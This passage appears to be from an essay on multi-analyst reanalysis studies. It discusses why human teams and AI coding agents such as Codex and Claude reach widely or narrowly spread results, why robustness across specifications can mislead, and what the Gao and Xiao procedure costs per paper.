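A wide spread in results may just mean that the question is vague, as when "volume" could mean dollar volume or share volume. Averaging a rise of 6.1% and a fall of 4.6% would answer neither question. The analyst should choose the relevant measure or report the two separately.

Poor analyses can also widen the spread, but they do not seem to explain most of it. Aczel and colleagues found no sign that researchers who rated their statistical expertise higher agreed more with the original results. Reanalyses that peers rated high-quality reached the original conclusion slightly less often than medium-quality ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, substantial disagreement remained after the auditor rejected a third of the runs. However, some published choices are plainly bad. In three of Gao and Xiao's ten papers,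 the validation agent rated the paper's own headline choice invalid.

Real uncertainty about the method remains. On the immigration question, the central 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one analysis would have been far too confident. However, the share of specifications that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because ten nearly identical specifications count ten times.

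A narrow spread can also mislead. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, the spread for trading volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points because 34 of them measured it in shares. All 150 Claude agents had also fitted a trend line, while 58% of human teams in a similar study calculated relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged the trend line, and agents do not always choose such similar methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a wider range.

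A result that holds across many specifications can still be wrong. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 specifications supported the claim, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the treatment had happened. A result can also be robust but useless, such as the finding that patients who stay longer receive more hospital meals, which would hold in all 60 specifications. Gao and Xiao's procedure cost a median of $56 per paper, so applying it to all 500 hypotheses from one exploratory run could cost about $28,000. It makes more sense for someone who knows the field to first choose a few relevant claims to test.
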